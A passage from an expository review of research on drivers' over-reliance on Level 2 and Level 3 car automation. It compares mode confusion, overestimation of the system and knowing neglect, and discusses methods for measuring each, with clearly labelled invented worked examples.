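For explaining over-reliance, then, it makes sense to reserve "mode confusion" for drivers who are wrong about which mode is active. But Haghzare and colleagues' definition is too strict, because it also requires the driver to understand the modes. It excludes a driver who thinks the car is still steering because she never learned that braking switches the steering off, even though she is wrong about the active mode.

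It is better to classify drivers by what they wrongly believe at the time than by how they came to believe it. Novakazi and colleagues may be right that preconceptions caused much of the trouble in Gothenburg, but a preconception can cause either error. It causes mode confusion if it leads a driver to think Level 3 is on, and overestimation if it leads her to expect too much of Level 2.

Under this definition, a driver who wrongly thinks Level 3 is on, and who also expects too much of Level 3, counts only as mode-confused. Researchers will miss her overestimation unless they ask both which mode she thought was on and what she thought it would do.

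## Why observed behaviour does not reveal the cause

Researchers can film a driver picking up her phone, but they have to infer what she believes about the car at that moment from what she does and says. Plum and Shi, who work at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, think that studies of mode awareness often draw this inference too readily. Researchers tend to conclude that a driver knows which mode is on if she does what it requires, and that she has lost track of it if she does something else.

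Psychologists call mode awareness a latent variable because nobody can observe it directly. Glances, hand positions and questionnaire answers are manifest variables, which researchers can record. Intelligence is also latent, while the score on an intelligence test is manifest. Before psychologists trust such a test, they check that its scores are consistent, don't depend on who gives the test, and reflect intelligence rather than, say, reading speed. Plum and Shi know of no established, standardised way to measure drivers' mode awareness.

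Psychologists often combine several observed measures and treat a strong correlation between them as a good sign. The correlation suggests that the measures have a common cause, but doesn't identify it. Boredom may make drivers look away more often, let go of the wheel and react late, so all three measures would correlate even if the drivers never lost track of which mode the car was in.

Methods for measuring mode awareness are also less developed than the number of papers suggests. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* covered work published between 1988 and 2019. Of the 218 articles collected, only 23 specifically evaluated mode awareness, and no tool in those 23 could assess mode awareness, mode confusion and the resulting errors together. In April 2026, Plum and Shi presented a newer review, *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions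 and Measures in Automated Driving*, as work in progress.

### Four paths from knowledge to behaviour

Plum and Shi use a tree diagram to show how a driver's knowledge leads to behaviour. The tree starts with what the driver knows about the modes in general and about which one is active. It branches first by whether that knowledge is correct, then by whether the driver behaves appropriately for the mode, because drivers can behave either way whether or not their knowledge is correct.

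| The driver's knowledge | Her behaviour | How she gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Suits the mode | She knows what the mode requires and does it |
| Correct | Does not suit the mode | She knows what it requires but does something else |
| Incorrect | Suits the mode | Coincidence, or the display nudges her into it |
| Incorrect | Does not suit the mode | She confuses the mode with another and acts accordingly |

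A driver may fail to supervise the car properly because they are confused about which mode is on or because they overestimate what the system can do. Drivers can also supervise properly without knowing which mode is on, so good supervision does not rule out mode confusion.

Plum and Shi write that a driver without mode awareness is unlikely to behave correctly, because she would do so only by chance. That probably underestimates how often such drivers behave correctly. A driver who mistakes manual driving for Level 2 still has reason to watch the road, and even one who thinks Level 3 is on may keep watching because she has done so for 20 years.

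The driver who texts a spouse in Level 2 could be doing so because she misunderstands the car or despite understanding it. Even if her knowledge is correct, many factors on Plum and Shi's list could lead her to reply, including her tolerance of risk, her workload, the traffic, the time of day and her condition. She might answer on an empty motorway but ignore the same message in busy one-lane roadworks, though she knows just as much about the car in both places.

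The tree has no separate path for a driver who knows that Level 2 is on but thinks the system can drive without her supervision. Her general knowledge of the modes is wrong, so she belongs in the half for incorrect knowledge. Plum and Shi describe drivers in that half as confusing one mode and its functions with another. If mode confusion is used in its narrow sense, that half needs another path for overestimation. All three paths to the wrong behaviour could look the same on a video of the driver.

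Leaving the phone alone doesn't reveal the cause either. A driver who wrongly thinks Level 3 is on may ignore her phone only because nobody has texted her.

### Two populations that look the same

Plum and Shi point out that each path through the tree has its own probability, and suggest that future research could calculate them. An example with invented figures shows how much these probabilities matter.

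Suppose that on a stretch of road, a driver's probability of looking away for too long is 0.6 if she is confused about the mode, 0.4 if she overestimates the system, and 0.1 if she makes neither mistake. Some drivers who make neither mistake knowingly neglect supervision, and others' attention drifts. In population A, 5% of drivers are confused and 25% overestimate the system. In population B, 14% are confused and 10% overestimate it. The table shows 1,000 drivers from each population.

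| Drivers | A: all | A: look away too long | B: all | B: look away too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused about the mode | 50 | 30 | 140 | 84 |
| Overestimate the system | 250 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Neither | 700 | 70 | 760 | 76 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |

An observer who counts look-aways cannot tell populations A and B apart, because the rate is 20% in both. The causes differ, however. Drivers who overestimate the system account for 50% of the look-aways in A and 20% in B, while confused drivers account for 15% in A and 42% in B.

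Bayes' rule gives the same answers directly from the probabilities. To find the probability that a driver who looks away is confused, multiply the probability that a confused driver looks away by the share of drivers who are confused, then divide by the overall probability of looking away:

- Population A: (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15
- Population B: (0.6 × 0.14) / (0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.76) = 0.084 / 0.20 = 0.42

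For overestimation, the same calculation gives 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 in A and 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 in B.

A look-away is still evidence of confusion, because in both populations it triples the probability that the driver is confused, from 5% to 15% in A and from 14% to 42% in B. But a researcher who doesn't know how common confusion is in a population can't calculate the probability that a driver who looks away is confused.

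Watching more drivers would give a more precise estimate of the 20% but would not reveal the cause, because many different mixtures of drivers produce that figure. With these probabilities, a third of drivers could be overestimating the system and nobody confused, or a fifth could be confused and nobody overestimating it. The problem is harder in real research, because researchers don't know the probabilities given here as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1.

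For simplicity, each driver in the example makes only one of the two errors. Including drivers who make both would add another unknown, so more mixtures of drivers would produce the same 20%.

### Glances, hands and side tasks

Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020) call gaze a good indicator of mode awareness in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, a BMW paper on how to measure it. They add that researchers need to compare gaze with something, such as a drive at another level of automation. This is sensible because people also look away when they drive manually.

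In 2016 Hergeth and three colleagues proposed gaze as a measure of trust in automation. It is also reasonable to use gaze as a measure of mode awareness, since a driver may look away because she trusts the system too much or because she is confused about which mode it is in. If she watches the road less in Level 2 than in manual driving, one researcher could therefore report poor mode awareness and another too much trust, using the same recording.

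Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on Level 2 for the UK's Department for Transport in *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*. They report that drivers paid less attention with Level 2 than in manual driving, and that inappropriate levels of trust reduced attention. They may be right about trust, but the drop in attention doesn't show that trust caused it, because boredom or mode confusion could have the same effect.

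A driver who is watching the road may not be supervising the car. In a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. The experiment included interviews, but Kurpiers and colleagues think these were too short to assess drivers' mental models or mode confusion.

A driver who takes her hands off the wheel in hands-on Level 2 may think Level 3 is on or trust the steering too much. She may also have tired arms, or want to see what the car will do. Hands on the wheel are also hard to interpret. Kurpiers and colleagues point out that a driver may hold the wheel in Level 3 for comfort or out of habit, while knowing which mode is active.

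Researchers use side tasks in two ways. Some count how often drivers choose to use a phone or eat, and treat this as a sign that they have stopped supervising. Others give drivers a task and measure how well they do it. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that researchers who use the second method assume a driver who is confused about the mode will do the task worse.

These methods could give opposite results for the same driver. If she is certain that Level 3 is on, she may play a game on the central screen and score well. Her choice to play would suggest mode confusion, but her high score would suggest the opposite. Van der Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that poor performance on a side task doesn't prove mode confusion and that researchers usually use such tasks to assess workload.

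Heart rate and skin response have a similar weakness. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that these measures may reveal stress or mental effort when a driver is confused. But a driver who is wrong and sure of herself has little reason to feel stressed, so the measures seem better suited to detecting uncertainty than confident mistakes.

### Slow take-overs

Slow reactions are more directly relevant to safety, but they don't identify the cause any better. Van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that fatigue or inattention can also delay a response. Kurpiers and colleagues add that the response depends on the driver's skill and familiarity with taking over.

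Suppose a Level 2 car fails to slow for stationary traffic and the driver brakes two seconds late. The brake-pedal data would be the same whether she thought Level 3 was on and was waiting for a take-over request, knew it was Level 2 but expected the car to brake, or was distracted by looking for somewhere to put her coffee.

Engineers who want cars to adapt to their drivers face the same problem. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) describes a mathematical model of drivers using conditional automation. In the model, up to three mental states change over time, and the driver starts or stops relying on the car when these states cross certain thresholds. An engineer can fit the model to one person's data, which would help account for differences between drivers. But its authors still planned to test whether eye tracking and heart rate helped infer the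 mental states.

As recently as August 2026, *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* said that cars would need a reliable way to estimate a driver's mental state in real time before they could adapt to it. A car with a gaze camera can warn a driver who looks away, but it would also need that estimate to fit the warning to her reason for looking away.

### What drivers say during and after the drive

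Asking drivers to think aloud can provide evidence that a camera can't. Van der Ploeg and colleagues quote a participant in the 2020 road study by Wilson and colleagues who found that he had to keep the car in its lane himself. "I realized that it wasn't steering itself," he said, and explained that he then noticed the missing symbol on the dashboard. His remark makes it fairly clear that he had thought the car was steering.

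He could say so only because he had discovered the mistake. Thinking aloud, like a questionnaire, can therefore miss confusion that drivers never notice. According to Kurpiers and colleagues, the instruction to talk may also change what drivers think and interfere with their driving. Having to keep describing what the car is doing gives drivers a good reason to check the display, so thinking aloud could prevent some of the mode confusion researchers want to observe.

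The comments can also be ambiguous. In the Gothenburg study, the researchers interpreted one driver's remark about the two systems in two different ways.

An interview after the drive may not reveal why a driver looked away, even though asking her seems more direct than observing her, because by then she knows how the drive turned out. If the car drifted out of its lane, she has learned that it wasn't steering and may find it hard to remember having thought otherwise. Kurpiers and colleagues warn that the delay before the interview can distort drivers' memories.

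Drivers may also want to justify themselves. One who knew she should have been watching might say she thought another mode was on, because that puts some of the blame on the display. Another who mixed up the modes might be embarrassed and say she knew which one was on. Researchers can't simply correct for this bias, because they don't know its direction.

Participants can also learn the right answer during the study. Van der Ploeg and colleagues report that a researcher's prompt often led drivers in Wilson's study to discover that they were wrong about the mode. A driver prompted this way may correctly explain the mode an hour later, even though she was confused before the prompt.

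Kurpiers and colleagues point out that repeated interviews may change a driver's mental model, because people learn by reproducing information. If a researcher asks before the drive what Level 2 requires, the driver may pay more attention to the difference between the modes than she would in her own car.

Boos and colleagues based their finding of knowing neglect on interviews after the drive, and some of their drivers may not have known the right answer until then. Interviewing people while they drive would reduce the memory problem, but Kurpiers and colleagues note that the conversation can distract them. They also note that researchers have to anticipate every possible misunderstanding in order to ask about it, which would still be true of interviews during the drive.

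### When the coding rule assumes the cause

Suppose a researcher analysing video of drivers classifies behaviour as mode confusion whenever a driver does something that the active mode doesn't allow. She applies this rule to the invented population A, finds 200 cases among 1,000 drivers and concludes that mode confusion is a common cause of poor supervision. She could hardly have concluded anything else, because every lapse in supervision counts as mode confusion under her rule.

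Only 30 of those 200 drivers were confused, so she has mislabelled 170. She has also missed 20 confused drivers who kept watching the road. In population B, the same rule would mislabel 116 drivers and miss 56 confused ones. Yet she would report the same rate of "mode confusion" for both populations.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned of this kind of circular reasoning in research on situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is going on around them. Researchers who infer poor awareness from poor performance can't then use the poor awareness to explain the performance. Flach still thought the term "situation awareness" was useful for describing a phenomenon. Similarly, a researcher can call an act "inappropriate for the mode" without saying anything about what the driver believed.

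Real researchers are usually more careful than the invented one, but some of their labels can lead readers to the same mistake. Kim and colleagues list taking hands off the wheel in Level 2 under "Mode Confusion" in their table, although they offer other explanations in the text. A reader who took the number from the table alone would miss that uncertainty. Novakazi and colleagues, writing about the same drives, warn against mistaking the form an error takes for its cause.

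A definition, like a coding rule, can obscure why a driver fails to monitor the road. Kurpiers and colleagues divide mode awareness into knowledge and behaviour, and propose measuring both. They recognise that a driver may know the mode and her responsibilities but neglect to monitor the road because she trusts the system too much. Under their definition, this neglect counts against her mode awareness even though she knows which mode is on. A careful reader could still use the separate knowledge measure to distinguish her from a driver who is confused about the mode, but not if the two measures were combined into a single score.

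Carmakers could easily credit the wrong remedy if they treat looking away from the road as mode confusion. According to Plum and Shi, researchers rarely study mode awareness directly and more often measure it when they evaluate displays. Suppose a carmaker tests a new display that has a larger mode icon and beeps when the driver looks away, and drivers then look away half as often. A carmaker that made this mistake would conclude that it had halved mode confusion, and might credit the icon. But the drivers may have known the mode all along and looked away less because of the beep.

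Supporters of the other explanations can make the same mistake. A researcher who assumes that any driver with a clear mode icon knows the mode could classify every instance of looking away as knowing neglect. A researcher who uses looking away as a measure of trust will find that drivers who look away trust the car more.

### The case for measuring behaviour anyway

Researchers who rely on behaviour can fairly reply to these objections that if nobody brakes for a stopped lorry, the car hits it whatever the driver believed. Kurpiers and colleagues argue that driving performance ultimately matters more than monitoring or knowledge for its own sake. An authority deciding whether to approve a car could reasonably test how many drivers fail to intervene in time, and refuse approval if too many fail, without establishing why.

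The cause matters more when someone has to choose a remedy. Suppose a better display could eliminate mode confusion in the invented populations, training could eliminate overestimation, and the drivers helped by either would then behave like those who make neither mistake. The display would reduce the share of drivers who look away for too long from 20% to 17.5% in A and 13% in B. Training would reduce it to 12.5% in A and 17% in B. A carmaker that knew only the original 20% could easily choose the less useful remedy.

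Plum and Shi still see a use for behaviour, but recommend combining it with other measures to rule out alternative explanations. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) took a similar approach to a related question, how far drivers felt responsible and in control. In a simulator, 24 people used partial automation to overtake other vehicles and had to act when it failed without warning. The researchers compared the drivers' actions with their ratings and comments. The more the driver and the car worked against each other on the steering wheel, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Steering data alone could have shown this conflict, but not how drivers perceived it.

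To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a measure on which they predict different results. If confused drivers and drivers who overestimate the system both look away and let go of the wheel, recording their hands as well as their eyes will do little to separate them. Researchers could ask drivers during the drive which mode is on. A confused driver should get it wrong, while a driver who overestimates the system or knowingly neglects supervision should get it right.

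## Measurements and experiments that can separate the explanations

A driver who thinks Level 3 is on and a driver who thinks Level 2 can manage alone may both read a phone for ten seconds, but they should answer questions differently, lapse at different times and respond to different remedies. The table lists the predictions for each explanation. They follow from the definitions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

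| What to look at | Mode confusion | Overestimation | Knowing neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When supervision lapses | Soon after a mode change, or a failed attempt at one | More and more over weeks of trouble-free use | When something else is tempting and the road looks easy |
| Direction of the error | Too little supervision or too much | Too little | Too little |
| Car with only one automated mode | Driver can be wrong only about whether it is on | Persists | Persists |
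| "Which mode is on?" | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| "What will the car do if traffic stops?" | Right for the mode she thinks is on | Too optimistic | Roughly right |
| Effect of a clear mode cue | She corrects herself at once | Little | Little, unless it also reminds her of her duty |
| Effect of a lesson on limits | Little | She supervises more | Little |
| What surprises her in a failure | That the system was off | That it was on and failed | The bad timing |

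In most rows of the table, a driver whose attention drifts unintentionally would look much like one who knowingly neglects monitoring. The main difference is that unintentional lapses should increase during a long drive and ease after a break, whatever distractions are available.

Each row separates only some of the explanations. A driver who names the mode correctly isn't confused about it, but researchers still have to ask her the question about stopped traffic to find out whether she overestimates what the car can do.

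### When supervision lapses

Most of the mode confusion that researchers have seen on real roads followed a mode change or a failed attempt at one. In Gothenburg, for example, all three drivers who were unsure of the mode when Level 3 ended had just had their first take-over request. But in Warwickshire, the researchers kept prompting drivers to switch modes, so there were many changes that confusion could follow. To establish that confusion clusters around changes, researchers would have to ask drivers about the mode as often during long, uneventful stretches as after mode changes.

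Confusion should also become rarer as drivers learn the controls, but one case counts against this. Mica Endsley recorded her experiences with a Tesla Model S for six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem, according to van der Ploeg and colleagues. The lever for cruise control and automated steering was directly below the indicator lever, and several times the car sped up when she had meant to change lanes. Using the wrong lever is a slip of the hand as much as a mistake about the mode, but it can easily leave a driver in a mode she did not choose.

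There is better evidence that lapses grow with trouble-free use, although overestimation isn't the only possible explanation. Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness*, had 49 people use Level 2 and Level 3 automation in a simulator over five blocks. Participants could work on a standard task on a screen whenever they felt safe and comfortable, and the researchers counted how often they touched the screen. Use of the task rose in both levels until the third block and then levelled off. It was higher and rose more steeply in Level 3.

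Drivers who kept confusing the two levels should have done the task about equally in both, so the gap suggests that most participants could tell them apart. Growing overestimation would explain the rise in Level 2. But people also relax as they get used to a simulator, and an instruction to do the task whenever it feels safe makes the duty to supervise less clear than in a real car.

### Errors in both directions

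If drivers mistake one mode for another, some should supervise more than they need to. Some did in Gothenburg, where nearly half of the observations classed as mode confusion involved drivers holding the wheel in Level 3. Overestimation can't explain those cases, but distrust can. Kurpiers and colleagues also warn that drivers may keep monitoring in Level 3 simply because they want to.

In cars without Level 3, researchers have mostly recorded errors in which drivers think more automation is on than there is. In all five confused moments in Warwickshire, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. Van der Ploeg and colleagues report that drivers in the 2020 road study by Wilson and colleagues believed Level 2 was on when they had only adaptive cruise control or no automation.

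The opposite error, believing the steering assistance is off when it is on, may be just as common and harder to detect. A driver who makes this error will steer, and in many cars steering switches the assistance off, so her belief becomes true before anyone can record that it was false. To catch such errors, researchers could count the times drivers switch automation off for no reason, which *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* lists as a measure already in use.

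### Cars with one automated mode

Drivers overestimate automation even in cars without Level 3. The owners in the IIHS surveys had systems no higher than Level 2, and many believed their systems could do things they couldn't. Mode confusion should be rarer in such cars because drivers have fewer modes to mix up, and Feldhütter and colleagues' comparison of drives with one and two automated levels supports this.

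Few cars have only one automated mode, though. A typical Level 2 car can also run on adaptive cruise control alone, so its driver has to know whether the car is controlling the speed and whether it is steering. The drivers in Wilson's study got this wrong. A study that lets participants answer only "on" or "off" would miss a driver who is right about the speed but wrong about the steering.

### What surprises the driver

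When something goes wrong, a driver's first reaction can reveal what the driver expected. Wilson's participant realised that the car "wasn't steering itself", so he had been wrong about the mode. Most of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track knew the automation was on and expected the car to deal with the obstacle, which suggests they overestimated its capability.

A confused driver can be surprised to find the system on as well as off, though the first is less familiar. One of the test drivers in van der Ploeg and colleagues' work was using Level 3 in slow traffic when the cars ahead pulled away and the car prompted him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor and nothing happened. "What was that? I couldn't press the throttle, it would not accelerate?" he said. He thought he had taken control, but the car was still driving. He was touching the wheel too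 lightly for the car to register his grip, and in Level 3 the accelerator had no effect until he held the wheel properly.

Researchers should ask drivers about surprise immediately, using an open question such as "What happened just then?" If they first ask "Did you know the steering was off?", they tell the driver it was off before she can say what she believed.

### Kurpiers and colleagues' two-part method

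Kurpiers and colleagues propose measuring what drivers know separately from what they do. Before driving, participants take a test on each system in the car. They rate their own knowledge on a seven-point scale, then state the two main features of each system in their own words, which an examiner scores. They also sort statements about limits, abilities and responsibilities by system or mark them true or false, and answer questions about the icons and how to switch each system on and off. They repeat the test after the drive so researchers can see whether their understanding has changed.

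The drive takes place in a simulator and follows a fixed order:

1. The participant gets used to the simulator.
2. She drives manually, which provides a baseline for where she looks.
3. She uses Level 2 for eight to ten minutes.
4. She uses Level 3 for about as long, until a take-over request ends it.
5. She uses Level 2 again. At the end, the car goes straight on at a bend without any warning.

Everything works perfectly until that last moment. Kurpiers and colleagues intend this as a worst case, because two systems that both drive flawlessly are hard to tell apart. Drivers need five to ten minutes to get used to a system but tire if the drive goes on much longer, so the researchers kept the stretches short.

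The main measure of behaviour is the attention ratio, the share of time in a stretch of driving that the participant spends looking at a given area, such as the centre of the road. Comparing each driver with her own baseline helps because people look around more in a harmless simulator than they would on a motorway. A driver who does what Level 2 requires should watch the traffic as much as she did in manual driving, and should watch it no less after using Level 3 than before.

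In a 2019 simulator study by Feldhütter and four colleagues, participants looked at the road centre 89% of the time in manual driving, 51% in the first stretch of Level 2 and 18% in the second. When the car failed at a bend, only 16% of participants intervened before it began to leave the road, and 29% had not intervened by the time it had completely left the road.

Kurpiers and colleagues call these figures a characteristic example of a deficit in mode awareness. But the fall from 89% to 51% came before the Level 3 stretch, when drivers were less likely to be mixing up the two levels. Trust in the steering, boredom or a decision not to bother all seem more likely explanations. Some of the missing glances may also have gone to the mirrors and instruments, which a supervising driver should sometimes check, but that can hardly explain a figure as low as 18%.

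Mode confusion could have caused the second fall in attention. But the fall also came after more faultless automation, when drivers had more reason to trust the car and were more likely to be tired. Kurpiers and colleagues acknowledge the problem of tiredness and suggest using a sleepiness scale. A better check would be a control group that spent the middle stretch in Level 2 instead of Level 3. If that group's attention also fell to 18%, Level 3 would not be the cause.

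The method's greatest weakness for separating the explanations is that nobody asks the driver during the drive which mode is on. The knowledge test can show that she expects too much of Level 2, and a trust questionnaire, which Kurpiers and colleagues also recommend, can support that finding. To determine whether she knew which mode was active, they rely on her knowledge of the icons and on questions after the drive, but a driver who knows every icon can still miss a change.

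They say nobody has yet tested the method's validity, partly because no accepted measure of mode awareness exists to compare it with. They also treat the lack of a significant difference between the two Level 2 stretches as a sign of mode awareness. That is risky in a small study, which will often find no significant difference even when drivers' attention has fallen.

### Pausing the drive to ask

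Researchers can find out most directly which mode a driver thinks is on by stopping the simulation without warning and asking her. They call this a freeze probe. The share of correct answers measures knowledge of the current mode and does not depend on where she was looking or how fast she reacted.

SWOV developed a test of this kind for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, published as *Who is driving?* (de Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025). The ministry wanted to measure mode confusion because the approval process for new cars does not yet seriously assess how well driver and system work together. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the researchers chose two cars on the market with several levels of automation and searched the manuals and owners' online forums for situations that might cause confusion. The researchers rebuilt those situations in a virtual-reality simulator, paused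 it and asked participants what mode the car was in. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe the results as promising for the technique.

When the simulation stops for a probe, the researcher should blank the dashboard so the driver can't read the answer off it. She should also ask how sure the driver is, to separate confident mistakes from guesses. Guessing matters when there are few modes, because many guesses will be right by chance. If a fifth of drivers don't know the mode and choose among three at random, about a third of them will be right, and the researcher will count only 13% of all drivers as wrong instead of the 20% who didn't know.

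After one probe, a driver will expect another and start checking the display, so her first answer is more informative than later ones. According to the systematic review, pausing the simulation also makes it less absorbing. On a real road, researchers can't pause traffic, and a driver can look at the dashboard before she answers.

Asking drivers which mode the car is in separates mode confusion from the other explanations, but it doesn't separate overestimation from knowing neglect. Two more questions would do that. The first is what the car would do if the vehicle ahead stopped now. The second is what the driver is supposed to be doing now, which would also identify drivers who know the mode and the car's limits but think they are allowed to text.

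### Working out the believed mode from gaze

On the road, no one can stop drivers every few minutes to ask which mode they think the car is in, so some researchers hope to infer this from drivers' gaze. As their title indicates, Haghzare and colleagues classified older drivers' gaze by whether the car was driving itself, as a preliminary step towards detecting mode confusion.

People look around differently when the car is steering, for example by spending less time looking at the centre of the road. A program that has learned the difference from recordings can judge from gaze alone whether someone is driving or being driven. If it judges that the person is being driven, but the car's log shows that the automation is off, the driver may be confused about which mode the car is in.

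Unlike a simple count of glances away from the road, this comparison should pick out drivers who think the automation is on when it is off. Drivers who overestimate Level 2 or knowingly neglect to supervise it also look around as if the car were driving itself, but the program raises no alarm because the automation is on. The program will also flag anyone who is distracted while driving manually, and if it distinguishes only "automated" from "manual", it can't detect a driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3.

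Because confusion is probably rare, even an accurate program could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it judges 90% of short stretches of manual driving correctly, and drivers wrongly think the automation is on in 100 stretches out of 10,000. If confused drivers look around exactly as they do when the car is driving, the program will flag 90 of those 100 stretches. It will also flag 990 of the 9,900 in which the driver knew she was driving. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8%, would be real. Researchers could still use the alarms to decide when to ask drivers which mode they think the car is in, which would be far more efficient than asking at random.

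### A model of the car's mode and the driver's belief

*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) describes how a driver's belief about the car's mode can differ from the actual mode. A Markov model describes something that moves between states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Here the states are the car's modes, and each mode has a set of probabilities for what the driver believes while the car is in it.

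In symbols, a<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that a car in mode i will be in mode j at the next step, and b<sub>ik</sub> is the probability that a driver whose car is in mode i believes it is in mode k. For each mode i, the a<sub>ij</sub> add up to 1 because the car must be in some mode next, and the b<sub>ik</sub> add up to 1 because the driver must believe the car is in some mode. Janssen and colleagues borrow two terms from signal detection theory for the driver's errors. A miss is believing that automation is on when it is off, which leaves the driver unprepared. A false alarm is believing that she has to act when the car is already doing so.

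They publish no measured probabilities, so the figures in this example are invented. A car is in Level 2 now, and the table covers the next minute.

| Car's mode a minute later | Chance of that mode | Chance the driver then believes Level 2 is on | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.9506 |
| Adaptive cruise control only | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.0030 |
| Manual | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

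The chance of a miss is 0.0030 + 0.0002, or about 0.3%. A researcher who asked drivers a minute after they had been in Level 2 would need more than 300 questions, on average, to find one miss. If she asked only when the car had dropped to adaptive cruise control, about one driver in seven would answer incorrectly. Researchers who ask at random moments could easily conclude that mode confusion hardly exists.

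Janssen and colleagues use the lever on a Tesla Model S to show how a driver's belief about the car's mode can diverge from the actual mode over time. One pull started adaptive cruise control, and two quick pulls added automated steering. Suppose a driver already has cruise control on and pulls twice, but the car registers only one pull. She believes she can just observe, but she still has to steer. At the next bend the car fails to follow the lane, and she realises her mistake. She pulls the lever twice again, the car registers both pulls, and her belief matches the car's mode again.

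The model treats "adaptive cruise control only" as three modes, depending on whether the driver chose it, reached it through a failed pull of the lever, or fell back into it by turning the wheel. The split is necessary because the driver's belief in the model depends only on the present mode. Without the split, a driver who had just pulled the lever twice would be no more likely to think the car was steering than one who had deliberately pulled it once. By this count, a car that most people would call Level 2 has at least six modes, only one of which fits the usual description of Level 2.

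For studying over-reliance, the framework is most useful as a list of things to measure. Researchers who use it have to state which mistakes they think are possible and which they have ruled out. A car with three known modes, plus one for anything unforeseen, has up to 32 links between modes and between modes and beliefs (2(N + 1)² for N known modes). Janssen and colleagues reduce these to 16 by dropping the unforeseen mode and the beliefs they consider unlikely.

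The model does not measure what drivers believe. Janssen and colleagues suggest estimating beliefs from actions that don't fit the correct belief, but a driver who overestimates the system or neglects her task also acts this way. Freeze probes would give cleaner estimates, and the systematic review proposes using them to build such a model. The framework also cannot currently represent overestimation, because a driver who believes Level 2 is on when it is on counts as correct, whatever she thinks Level 2 can do.

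### What TNO tested on a BMW

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO wanted to know whether an approval authority could find causes of mode confusion before a car goes on sale. They tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf. The car had hands-on and hands-free Level 2 systems and a Level 3 system for motorway queues at up to 60 km/h.

They first used the owner's manual to draw a diagram of every mode and every route between modes. They then worked out what the driver would have to see, understand and do along two of those routes, and asked at each point whether the driver might miss the signal or misread it. Finally, they checked the diagrams against the car in road tests.

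The manual was a poor guide to how the car changed modes. The car displayed that hands-free Level 2 was ready, then switched from hands-on mode when the driver let go of the wheel. From the manual, the researchers had expected it to switch by itself when conditions allowed. The manual also left unclear which mode would follow Level 3. When the researchers went from Level 2 to Level 3 and Level 3 ended, the car returned to manual control. Two of the Gothenburg drivers got this same change wrong in a different car.

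The episode with the accelerator happened during the other transition, from Level 3 back to manual driving. Another such transition began as the car approached roadworks, with a warning that Level 3 was "ending soon" but no countdown. The test driver took the warning as an early reminder, but was watching the road anyway and took over promptly when the alarm sounded.

TNO's researchers relied on notes and remarks from test drivers who knew the car's design and were looking for problems. They recruited no participants, did no eye tracking and asked no standard questions about the mode. Van der Ploeg and colleagues caution that an assessor's experience could bias the result. Their tests identify places where an ordinary driver might lose track of the mode, and so where a researcher should ask about it, but the tests don't show how many drivers would.

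### Changing the display

If mode confusion causes over-reliance, a clearer mode display should reduce over-reliance. If nothing else about the display changes, it should not affect how much drivers overestimate the car's capability. Few experiments have changed only the clarity of the mode display.

The online simulation in *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (2022) compared displays that showed drivers how reliable the automation was with displays that showed them their task. Some versions of each also gave advance notice of changes. Participants thought aloud as they watched the simulated drives. They found the display easiest to understand when it showed reliability and gave advance notice, and the notice did not overload them or lead them to over-rely on the car.

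This is useful to a designer but does little to separate the explanations. Reliability information can correct a driver who expects too much of the system, and advance notice helps her keep track of the mode, so the combination could have helped with either error. People watching a simulated drive online also have little opportunity to neglect a real duty.

*The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding* (2025) varied the visual display in a Level 2 car to study how well drivers understood who was in control and whether they had to hold the wheel. It found no effect of the display on their trust in the car. If that result holds up, researchers can change what drivers know about the mode without changing how much they trust the automation, which any experiment separating mode confusion from overestimated capability needs to do. However, trust is only a rough stand-in for beliefs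 about the car's ability, and failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

Novakazi and colleagues tried a display in Gothenburg that was meant to be clearer. It did not reduce errors, but it seems to have been less clear than the old one about holding the wheel.

Drivers can notice lights at the edge of their vision without looking down, which makes such lights an attractive alternative to icons. The BMW that TNO tested has coloured lights in the rim of the steering wheel. According to the manual, they glow green during assisted driving, but in the tests they lit up only for take-over requests, even though the researchers had switched the option on. A driver who relied on the manual would have looked for a green light that did not appear. Anyone who tests such lights should first confirm that drivers see them and know what they mean.

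### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Training experiments can separate overestimation from knowing neglect by teaching some drivers what the car will miss and telling others to watch the road at all times, without mentioning the car's limits. Drivers who overestimate the car should gain more from learning its limits. Those who already know the limits may respond only to a reminder of their duty, if they respond at all.

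The studies so far don't fit this neatly. The lesson on the car's limits at the Swedish test track had little visible effect on crashes, but several drivers had still expected the car to brake. Half an hour of smooth driving may have outweighed the classroom lesson, as it seems to have outweighed the cautious material in Singer and Jenness's study.

The regular messages in Hecht and colleagues' simulator study were closer to a lesson on responsibility, and they kept drivers watching the road. Nearly all the drivers knew what Level 2 required of them, so the messages probably helped by renewing their attention or their willingness to supervise the car.

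### Why a remedy that works proves little

A new mode display can reduce over-reliance among drivers who were never confused, for example if it also beeps when they look away.

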